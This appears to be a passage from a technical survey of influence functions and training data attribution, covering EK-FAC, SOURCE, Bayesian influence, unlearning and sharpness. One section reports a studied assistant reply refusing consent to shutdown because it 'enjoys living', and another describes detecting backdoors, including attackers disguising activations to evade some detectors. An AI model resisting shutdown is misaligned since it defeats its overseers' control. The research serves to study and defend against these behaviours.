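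### Which audit questions the PBRF answers

The PBRF is useful for deciding which training examples to read. It ranks them by how much they support an output of the current model, assuming that the weights move only a little and other predictions stay about the same. An auditor who can read only 100 documents out of millions needs such a ranking. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is also good enough for finding mislabelled examples and for studying *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants examples to change a model's behaviour. Neither task depends on the exact result of retraining.

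To know whether the next version of a model will still misbehave without certain documents, a developer needs to predict the result of cold-start retraining. The correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 above give no reason to trust influence functions for this prediction. Influence functions are also a poor guide to how an ability first developed. Grosse and colleagues expect the PBRF to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of a model's internal representations, because it describes only small changes around the final weights.

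Influence estimates can also fail when many documents are removed at once, even in a converged, convex model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training documents affect a weight $w$. Each of them has loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, and the average loss includes a penalty of $0.0005w^2$. Training ends at $w=0.909$. The influence formula predicts the effect of removing one of these documents to within about 1 percent. Adding up the influences of all 100 predicts that $w$ falls by 0.083, but removing them all actually reduces it to zero. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, but these documents provided most of it. Bae and colleagues likewise found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data. Small individual scores therefore don't show that removing a whole category of documents would have little effect.

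One can also estimate the effect of rewriting a document by subtracting the influence of the old version from that of the new one. Koh and Liang point out that the rewrite can be large, because the formula only needs the document's share of the loss to be small. They tested a version of this on an image classifier with all but the last layer frozen. For each test image, they changed one training image in a way people can't see and retrained the last layer, which flipped the prediction for 335 of 591 test images. The estimate is less certain for a whole language model, because it describes the initial effect of shifting a little weight from one version to the other. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls the method "inherently a local reweighting analysis" for this reason.

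Recent papers differ on what the scores estimate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, treats its scores as approximating the PBRF. *Under the Influence* (2026) defines the target as leave-one-out retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also starts from retraining, but then switches to the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which in effect makes the PBRF the target. Because an audit's formula can estimate something other than its stated aim, readers need to check both.

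### How long the predictions last

Influence functions might still predict what happens if training continues from the current weights with one example weighted differently. Schioppa and colleagues studied how long such predictions last. They proved that the distance between the original and altered runs is at most

$$C\,\epsilon\,S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and $A$ and $C$ are constants that limit how fast the gradient can change. The exponential is possible because the loss isn't convex. Along a direction with negative curvature, every gradient step widens the distance between two runs that began almost together.

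This is only an upper bound, so they also measured the distance between paired runs of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Both runs in each pair used the same batches in the same order. The distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase for BERT, its logarithm rose by 30 to 130 for each unit of $S$. At a rate of 100, with a learning rate of 0.00002, which is common for BERT, the distance would grow about 2.7-fold every 500 steps.

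They then tested the influence scores by reducing the weight of one training example at a time, using 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Because the fixed batch order had removed one source of noise, this is strong evidence against using the scores to predict the results of long retraining runs, at least for these two models. Methods that follow the training path, such as SOURCE, don't assume that the model has reached a minimum of the loss.

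The damping constant also implies a limit on training time. Bae and colleagues note that the distance penalty acts much like stopping training after a limited number of steps. Along a flat direction with constant slope $s$, training for $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta ts$, while the damped formula moves them by $s/\mu$. The two agree when $t=1/(\eta\mu)$, which is 10,000 steps if $\eta$ and $\mu$ are both 0.01. The BERT results suggest that the predictions can fail long before training reaches $1/(\eta\mu)$ steps.

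Short-term predictions can still be useful. To correct a model's mistake on a test example, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned the model on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much more often than relabelling random examples from the wrongly predicted class. For the ResNet, whose influence scores were less accurate, it raised the success rate by only 2 percent.

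### EK-FAC and language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. The usual algorithm, LiSSA, approximates $(G+\mu I)^{-1}\nabla f$ iteratively. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and has to start again for every query. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters by using *EK-FAC*, which approximates each layer's curvature once and reuses the result for every query.

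For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the gradient on one token is the layer's input vector combined with a vector of slopes for its outputs. EK-FAC works as follows:

1. Average the products of pairs of inputs to get an $M\times M$ matrix, and the products of pairs of output slopes to get a $P\times P$ matrix. To make the result approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix, draw the target tokens from the model's own predictions.
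2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pair, one from each matrix, defines a direction in the layer's weight space, for a total of $MP$ directions.
3. Project actual gradients onto each direction and average the squares. These averages serve as the eigenvalues.
4. Add the damping constant to each eigenvalue and divide by the result.

An older method, K-FAC, multiplies the eigenvalues of the two matrices instead of taking the third step. That would be correct if inputs and output slopes were independent. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues but keeps the same eigenvectors, and it still ignores curvature between layers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) argues that EK-FAC is much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. However, its analysis assumes the EK-FAC eigenvectors are exactly right, which leaves out an important source of error.

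Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping constant to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. If a layer with a million weights had eigenvalues proportional to $1/i$, about 70 percent of them would exceed this constant. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptrons, which contain most of a Transformer's weights, and treated the attention weights as fixed.

Computing a gradient for every document would have taken as much computing power as pretraining, so "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" either used a keyword filter to choose 10,000 passages for a query, or scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and reused each passage's gradient for many queries. The filter is biased towards passages that repeat the query's words. The scan covers only a fraction of the training data, so it has probably missed passages more influential than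 those it found.

They validated the estimates against the PBRF. For several small networks, they solved the PBRF accurately for 500 random training examples. For a language model with 810 million parameters, they approximated it for five queries by running many optimisation steps. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both matched it better than the plain inner product of two gradients, which leaves out curvature. In the language model, the passages that ranked highest by the inner product had no visible connection to the query. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also leaves out curvature, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the end of training. The cosine stops long gradients from dominating the ranking, but it doesn't correct for differences in curvature.

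The validation didn't include the 52-billion-parameter model or retraining. Grosse and colleagues also say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they ultimately want to understand.

### Shutdown and other safety queries

In one query, a user tells an assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a government's right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man near death in a desert.

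In another query, the user proposes a trade in which the assistant gives slightly harmful answers now and extra harmless ones later. The assistant refuses, partly because the trade would cause a race to the bottom. For the smaller model, the most influential training passage was about parody and contained the phrase "race to the bottom". For the largest model, it was about designing an AI agent's objectives so that the agent does no damage while exploring.

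The influence was spread over many passages. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1. The top passage for the trade query in the largest model scored 0.126, which is about a 13 percent increase in probability. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries with plotted scores had a passage above 1. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Removing a handful of documents probably wouldn't have prevented replies like these.

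Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing replies like the one about shutdown come from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. The passages support imitation as a source, but they are weaker evidence against planning because the method can only rank training passages. A model that had learned to plan from stories about machines that resist shutdown might produce a similar list.

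The influence estimates are also for smaller, pretrained models, whereas the assistant that gave the replies was larger and had been fine-tuned. The results therefore suggest how such a reply became possible before fine-tuning, but they can't explain why the assistant gave it rather than another.

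## Predicting what happens when the training data change

An auditor only has to find the documents worth reading, but a developer who wants to filter a dataset, reweight it or remove a document's effect needs to know how the resulting model would behave. Influence functions predict this poorly in many networks, though part of the apparent failure comes from how researchers tested them.

### Testing predictions by retraining

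The standard test is now the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, computed it in four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average the quantity of interest, such as the loss on one test example.
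3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gives to the examples in it.
4. Take the rank correlation between these sums and the measured averages, then average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order.

Random variation between training runs can swamp the effect of removing a single example, although removing one seems a more direct test than comparing random subsets. Suppose changing the seed shifts a model's output by about 0.1, and each of 10,000 training examples shifts it by 0.001 in one direction or the other. Measuring one example's effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Random halves of the dataset differ in thousands of examples, so the outputs of models trained on them vary by about 0.05. Averaging ten runs per half reduces the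 noise from seeds to about 0.03, which is low enough to compare the halves.

The LDS of every method that Bae and colleagues tested fell sharply when each subset left out only one example. In linear and logistic regression, where they could compute the exact minimum, influence functions scored well even with only one example left out. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than fundamentally incompatible with influence functions. The weak correlations with cold-start retraining in the earlier PBRF experiments may therefore partly reflect noise.

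The LDS measures only how well a method ranks training subsets by their effect, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold gets the same score as one that gets the sizes right. It also uses random halves of the training data, which rarely leave out all the documents of one kind. If 100 documents produce a behaviour, nearly every subset keeps between 40 and 60 of them, so a high LDS is weak evidence about what happens when a filter removes all 100.

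*Subset-removal tests* resemble filtering more closely. Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that a model classified correctly. For each one, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most supportive, retrained the model three times and checked whether the prediction became wrong. With a better method, the same number of removals flips more predictions. Testing one method this way can take 1,800 training runs.

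### Following an example through every update

*Unrolled differentiation* does not assume that training reached a minimum. It works out how a small reduction in one example's weight would have changed each training step, and carries the change forward to the final model. Let $r_k$ be the resulting change in the model's weights at step $k$, per unit of reduction. For plain SGD with step size $\eta_k$ and batches of $B$ examples,

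$$r_{k+1}=(I-\eta_kH_k)\,r_k+\frac{\eta_k n_k}{B}\,\nabla L_z(\theta_k),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $n_k$ is the number of times example $z$ appears in the batch. The last term is the push that $z$ gave the weights at this step, with its sign reversed. The term before it shows how the step alters the difference built up so far.

With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, so almost none of it is left after 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 99 percent of it remains after the same number of steps. An example's effect therefore depends on when it appeared and how long training continued, and the influence formula includes neither.

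Unrolling usually works backwards from the final model and needs the weights from every training step. As of 2024, the largest model anyone had done this for exactly had about 300,000 weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues run the calculation forwards instead, which avoids storing those weights, but each pass covers only one example or one fixed group. Unrolling also gives only a derivative, which describes the effect of a small change in how examples are weighted. Removing a large group of examples can alter the course of training in ways the derivative misses.

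### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The recurrence then becomes a geometric series. For a segment of $K$ steps with step size $\eta$, the gradient component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$ gets multiplied by approximately

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

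and the result, divided by the number of training examples, is the predicted effect of removing $z$. If $\eta K=10$, the multipliers are:

| Eigenvalue | Undamped inverse | SOURCE, one segment | Inverse with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0 | infinite | 10 | 10 |

With one segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with a damping constant of $1/(\eta K)$. The length of training determines this constant, so the user doesn't have to guess it. The main remaining difference is that SOURCE averages gradients and curvature over the segment, while an influence function takes both from the final model.

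Each later segment multiplies the effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature of that segment's loss. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, with $\eta K=10$ in the second stage, less than 0.01 percent of the first dataset's effect survives in directions where the second loss has a curvature of 1, compared with 90 percent where the curvature is 0.01. If the approximation holds for chat assistants, pretraining documents affect them mainly through directions in which the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat.

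In most experiments, Bae and colleagues used six saved checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. A quicker version averages the weights within each segment first. They also tested TracIn, which adds up inner products of gradients at the checkpoints, and Hydra, which unrolls training but sets all curvature to zero. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the LDS values were:

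| Method | One model | Scores averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, quicker version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Hydra's low score suggests that unrolling needs a reasonable estimate of the curvature to work.

To test non-converged models, Bae and colleagues randomised 30 percent of the labels or target values and trained for only three epochs, saving one checkpoint per epoch. SOURCE scored highest, and influence functions scored below TracIn, which they had beaten in the earlier tests. The most informative check used linear models, where multiple minima are not a problem. SOURCE's lead over influence functions on these models was largest after a few epochs and shrank as training continued, so early stopping alone can cause much of the gap.

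In a two-stage test, Bae and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by four different angles, then on digits rotated by a fifth. The task was to predict how the first dataset affected the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the researchers pooled the two datasets when applying them. SOURCE did better on this test and on a similar one with photographs and drawings. In both the non-converged and two-stage settings, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten models.

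The largest model in these experiments was GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on a small text collection. The two-stage tests used the same classification task in both stages, whereas a chat assistant's training stages differ in both data and objective.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Training is random, so retraining without a given document could produce many different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore try to predict the whole distribution of these models. In a small regression problem, they found a data point whose removal hardly moved the average prediction but made retrained models disagree much more. The LDS measures only the average, so it would miss most of this effect. The spread can matter more for safety, because average behaviour may barely change even if filtering raises the share of runs that produce a dangerous model from 1 to 5 percent.

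They also proved that unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions even if the loss isn't convex, under these assumptions:

- The loss has bounded curvature that changes smoothly, and the weights and their response stay bounded during training.
- The step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not, as with step sizes proportional to $1/k$.
- Training approaches a local minimum rather than a saddle point.
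- At the minimum, the removed example's gradient has no component along flat directions.
- The nonzero Hessian eigenvalues at the minima all exceed some positive number.
- From any nearby point, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges quickly enough to a minimum.

The response then approaches

$$H^{+}\nabla L_z+\text{a component along flat directions}.$$

The *pseudoinverse* $H^+$ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. The flat component depends on the path that training took, and influence functions can't predict it. The flat component made little difference in a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, because the gradients of the measured outputs lay almost entirely outside the flat directions. Late in training, predictions from unrolling correlated with those from influence functions at about 0.9.

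The theorem does not require a single minimum, but it still requires convergence. It also assumes a gap between zero and nonzero eigenvalues, while Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues in their language model followed a power law with no visible gap. The result helps explain why influence functions work in small networks after long training. It gives much less support for using them on a language model whose training stopped after one pass through the data.

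### Influence from sampled weights

The *local Bayesian influence function* avoids inverting the Hessian. It asks how two losses vary together when the weights move around near their trained values. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the distribution

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i b_iL_i(\theta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big),$$

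where $b_i$ is the weight of example $i$, normally 1, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the trained weights. Let $f$ be the quantity to predict. Changing $b_i$ alters both the exponential and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating both gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[f]}{\partial b_i}=-\mathbb E[L_if]+\mathbb E[L_i]\,\mathbb E[f]=-\mathrm{Cov}(L_i,f).$$

If the loss on a training example tends to rise and fall with the loss on a test example, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss.

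The covariance formula needs neither a zero gradient nor an invertible Hessian. When the quadratic model holds, the formula's leading term is the damped influence function. The formula can also capture effects that the influence function misses, as in the network with output $w^2$. With 1,000 observations that average 0, training ends at $w=0$, where the output has zero slope, so the influence function predicts that no example has any effect. But adding one observation of 1 moves the output at the minimum to 0.001. With $\gamma=1$, the covariance formula predicts that the average output of the sampled networks will rise by about 0.00026, which exactly matches the rate at which this average starts to rise as the new observation gains weight.

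To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), the same sampler that researchers use for the local learning coefficient. Each update takes a small step down the minibatch gradient, pulls the weights slightly back towards $\theta^*$ and adds random noise:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big[n\beta\,\hat g+\gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\big]+\text{noise of variance }\varepsilon.$$

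The factor $n\beta$ determines the weight of the data relative to the noise. The user records the loss on every training and test example at each sampled point, then computes the covariances.

Kreer and colleagues compared the method with EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-9 with two million weights. Over five repetitions, the LDS values agreed within the margin of error. The Bayesian method did slightly better when the researchers scored and retrained on small portions of the dataset, and EK-FAC did slightly better on large ones. Both methods' scores varied substantially from one repetition to the next. The setup may explain some of this variation, because the researchers trained the model used to compute the scores for eight epochs but the retrained models for only one, and they apparently trained just one model per subset.

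The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the plain inner product of gradients and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, even after a wide search for good settings. In the quadratic model, the chosen settings correspond to a damping constant of $\gamma/(n\beta)=62.5$ for the average loss. Damping that heavy should make the Bayesian scores resemble the plain inner products, so the drop from 0.198 to 0.110 probably comes from poor sampling, which Kreer and colleagues also blame.

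EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the ResNet. On the largest language model timed, with 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster for 18 queries and 400 training passages. This comparison favours the Bayesian method, because EK-FAC's large initial computation saves time only when there are many scores to compute. The paper includes no retraining tests at this size, so there is no evidence that the faster scores are accurate.

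### Detecting unusual mechanisms

The same covariance can also help detect answers that a model produced abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests this mainly on *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The user needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples, but not the training data. SGLD produces nearby versions of the model, and the detector correlates each trusted example's loss across these versions with the loss on the original model's answer to the new input. Low correlation with all the trusted examples is a warning sign.

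On image models, the method averaged 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of backdoor defence, across seven attacks and four datasets. The next best method scored 0.83. On language models, it gave a triggered input a higher anomaly score than a normal one at least 98 percent of the time for every type of backdoor tested. It also worked when attackers had disguised the model's internal activations, a tactic that defeated detectors that rely on those activations.

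Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the quadratic model to explain why the detector works. A hidden backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the loss on trusted data is flat. Its gradients should then differ greatly from those of trusted examples. The detector can work even if this argument is inexact, and they confirmed the prediction only in a toy model. Nearly all the evidence concerns backdoors inserted on purpose. Preliminary tests suggest that the method also flags unfamiliar images, so an alarm means that the input is unusual, but the answer may still be harmless.

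### Is the quadratic model wrong, or only its inverse?

When an influence function predicts retraining badly, either the quadratic model is inaccurate or the software has inverted its curvature matrix badly. EK-FAC only approximates the inverse, and it makes further simplifications for convolutional networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two sources of error by keeping the influence formula and improving only the inversion.

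Their algorithm, ASTRA, looks for the vector $x$ that satisfies $(G+\mu I)x=\nabla f$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\mu$ the damping constant. It starts from the EK-FAC answer, measures how far $x$ is from satisfying the equation, and uses EK-FAC again to turn that error into a correction:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,(G_{\text{EK-FAC}}+\tilde\mu I)^{-1}\big[(G+\mu I)x-\nabla f\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how much of the correction to apply, and $\tilde\mu$ is a separate damping constant. The products with $G$ are computed on minibatches and include the interactions between layers that EK-FAC leaves out. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while LiSSA can need far more.

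For the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, averaging scores over several models gave an LDS of 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. Both methods used the same quadratic model and damping constant, so most of EK-FAC's shortfall in this network came from the inversion. On many tasks, ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 with a single model, and averaging often raised this to 0.6. ASTRA also improved SOURCE in most settings.

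On FashionMNIST, the advantage of accurate inversion became much clearer after averaging over models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main limitation there was relying on a single model, and that the quality of the inversion mattered only after averaging had reduced this limitation.

This seems to conflict with the PBRF experiments, in which solver error was usually far smaller than the differences caused by retraining. But those experiments removed one example at a time, so random variation between runs may have accounted for much of those differences. The LDS averages over seeds, which makes solver error easier to detect.

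Wang and colleagues also found that flat directions contain useful information. On two image datasets, restricting the calculation to strongly curved directions lowered the LDS considerably. This is evidence against Schioppa and colleagues' suggestion to keep only the largest eigenvalues, at least for predicting the effects of retraining. Stopping an iterative solver early causes a similar problem. After $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$, the standard method behaves as if the damping constant were larger by $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 iterations, this adds 0.1, which can outweigh the curvature in most directions.

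Even ASTRA's scores leave much of the variation between retrained models unexplained. Inverting the curvature matrix more accurately won't help if the effects of training examples aren't additive, or if retraining moves the model outside the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

### Finding the data behind a known behaviour

Retraining can also show whether influence functions find the documents that taught a model something. *Under the Influence* trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several properties, such as a grammatical pattern, it compared a model trained on the full data with one trained without the sentences that contain the property. It then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

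With 5.6 billion tokens of training data, removing sentences with words such as "any" and "ever" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86 to 54 percent. Facts were harder to remove. The Wikipedia-trained model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported. The filter removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a city and its country, and many that mentioned only one. The model trained on the filtered data lost only 261 of the known facts and got some others right that the full model had missed. The filter may have overlooked unusual names, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge should expect some of it to remain after similar filtering.

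The share of removed sentences among the ten highest-ranked ones depended strongly on the property:

| Property | Best share among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few...", "there are many..." | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | up to 51% |
| "Any", "ever" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

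K-FAC did best on the grammatical patterns, and TrackStar, which simplifies the curvature further, did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25, a keyword search, found sentences with "himself" or "herself" perfectly, so a search is worth trying before computing influences.

Some of these percentages are optimistic because the rankings used the difference between a sentence's influence on the right answer and on a wrong alternative, and an auditor often has no such pair. Using the right answer alone worked about as well for some properties but was not enough for "any" or "himself".

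A sentence outside the removed set can still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two parts, and 19 percent mentioned both. *Under the Influence* did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* ran that kind of test for grammar and found that removing influential sentences outside the filter lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

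All these models came from a single training seed. The results support using influence scores to suggest what a filter should cover, but the developer still has to retrain to find out whether the filter works.

### Unlearning with a single Newton step

*Unlearning* tries to remove the effect of some training data without starting again. The simplest second-order method takes one Newton step on the loss over the remaining data. If $g_r$ and $H_r$ are the gradient and Hessian of that loss at the trained weights, the new weights are

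$$\theta^-=\theta^*-H_r^{-1}g_r.$$

An influence function uses the Hessian of the loss on the full dataset, while the Newton step uses the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. The difference matters when the removed data supplied much of the curvature. In the earlier example, where 100 documents pulled a weight $w$ towards 1, the influence function predicted that removing them would lower $w$ only from 0.909 to 0.826. The Newton step moves $w$ to 0, the same value retraining would give, because the only loss left is a small quadratic penalty.

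For other convex losses, the step is not exact, but one can bound its error. Suppose that the curvature of the remaining loss is at least $m>0$ in every direction, and that the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. After a step $\delta$, the leftover gradient has a norm of at most $\tfrac12M\|\delta\|^2$, so the weights lie within

$$\frac{M}{2m}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

of the retrained solution. When one example out of $N$ is removed, $\|\delta\|$ is proportional to roughly $1/N$, so the bound shrinks as $1/N^2$. If $m=0.01$, $M=1$ and the step has length 0.001, the error is at most 0.00005.

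Even a tiny error could reveal something about the removed example. The developer can hide the error by adding random noise to the weights, as long as the noise is large compared with the bound on the error. No statistical test can then reliably distinguish the result from a model retrained without the example and given the same noise. This guarantee, called *certified removal*, covers a limited number of deletions because the errors add up, and the developer eventually has to retrain.

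The guarantee does not hold for deep networks because their curvature has no positive lower limit. Damping makes the step computable, but it can preserve what the developer wants to remove. In the example with 100 documents, a damping constant of 0.01 leaves $w$ at 0.826, no better than the influence function. Without the weight penalty, training would have taken $w$ to 1, and the remaining data would provide no gradient to move it back. The damped Newton step would then leave $w$ at 1, while retraining from an initial value of 0 would leave it at 0.

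If a model hasn't converged, a Newton step meant to unlearn an example also trains the model further. For example, the two-weight network that stopped at an output of 1.21 has 100 training examples whose targets average 1. After one example with target 2 is removed, a Newton step lowers the output to 1.017. The same step with no example removed would lower it to 1.025, so almost all of the change comes from further training.

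A developer can keep the guarantee by fixing the earlier layers before using any sensitive data, then training only the last layer on those data with a weight penalty. If the earlier layers have learned from the sensitive documents, a Newton step on the last layer can't remove what those layers learned.

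## Judging generalization from sharpness

The tools discussed so far use curvature to predict the effect of a particular change, such as deleting a weight or removing a document. Some researchers also treat low curvature, where the loss rises slowly around the trained weights, as a sign that the model will *generalize*, meaning do well on inputs it has not seen. Such a sign would be valuable for safety because developers can test a model on only a tiny share of the inputs it will receive.

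### The argument for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the original argument in *Flat Minima* (1997). Rounding the weights coarsely around a flat minimum doesn't raise the loss much, so the weights take fewer bits to write down. A model with a short description has less room to memorise chance patterns in its training data. In the quadratic model, dividing the curvature along an eigenvector by four doubles the rounding error that a given loss tolerance allows, which saves one bit. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required the minimum to be about equally flat for every weight.

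A more common intuition is that new data shift the loss landscape slightly. If the bottom of a bowl with curvature $\lambda$ moves by a distance $d$, the loss at the trained weights rises by $\tfrac12\lambda d^2$. For a shift of 0.1, the rise is 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and 0.5 if it is 100.

The idea became popular after Keskar and colleagues published *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017). They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the trained weights. Models trained with large batches tended to end at sharper minima and generalize worse than models trained with small batches. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that small batches also led to wider basins in a language model with 170 million parameters. Their theory implies a trade-off, however, because the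 lower noise of large batches lets training reach a lower loss.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that one can change a network's sharpness without changing what it computes. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, every point $(k, 1/k)$ gives the same output for every input. The Hessian there is

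$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1/k^2 & 1\\ 1 & k^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $k^2+1/k^2$ and 0. Both the largest eigenvalue and Keskar and colleagues' kind of measure depend heavily on $k$:

| Weights | Output for input 1 | Largest eigenvalue | Largest loss within a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 3, 1/3 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.046 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, a step of 0.1 is enough to delete the second weight.

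The example also shows the flaw in the shifting-landscape intuition. Suppose the target for new data is 1.1 instead of 1. The loss is then 0.005 at every $k$, because the output is the same. The nearest solution has moved by about 0.07 at $k=1$ but by only 0.01 at $k=10$, and this smaller shift exactly cancels the effect of the greater sharpness on the loss.

Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, rescaling the weights can turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, the same rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. In the other direction, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites constructions of flat solutions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs.

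The objection rules out sharpness as a complete explanation of generalization, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such lopsided weights. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant in the two-weight network, so weights that start equal end at $k=1$. Weight decay also pushes towards $k=1$, where $a^2+b^2$ is smallest. Sharpness could therefore still be informative among models trained the same way.

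### Scale-adjusted sharpness

One reply is to measure each step relative to the size of the weight it changes. *Scale-adjusted sharpness*, usually called adaptive sharpness, is the largest rise in loss over all steps $\delta$ with

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\theta_i}\right)^2\le\rho^2.$$

For a small radius $\rho$ at a minimum, this equals $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $|\theta_i|\,h_{ij}\,|\theta_j|$. In the two-weight network, every entry of that matrix is 1 regardless of $k$, so its largest eigenvalue is always 2. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that the adjustment also handles the rescaling that normalisation layers allow.

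The scale-adjusted measure doesn't handle every symmetry. Suppose a network has two hidden units and output $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$, with target 1. One solution sets $a_1=b_1=1$ and the other two weights to 0. Another sets all four weights to about 0.71. Both compute the same function, and the ordinary largest eigenvalue is 2 for both. The scale-adjusted value is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the adjustment introduces a difference between them.

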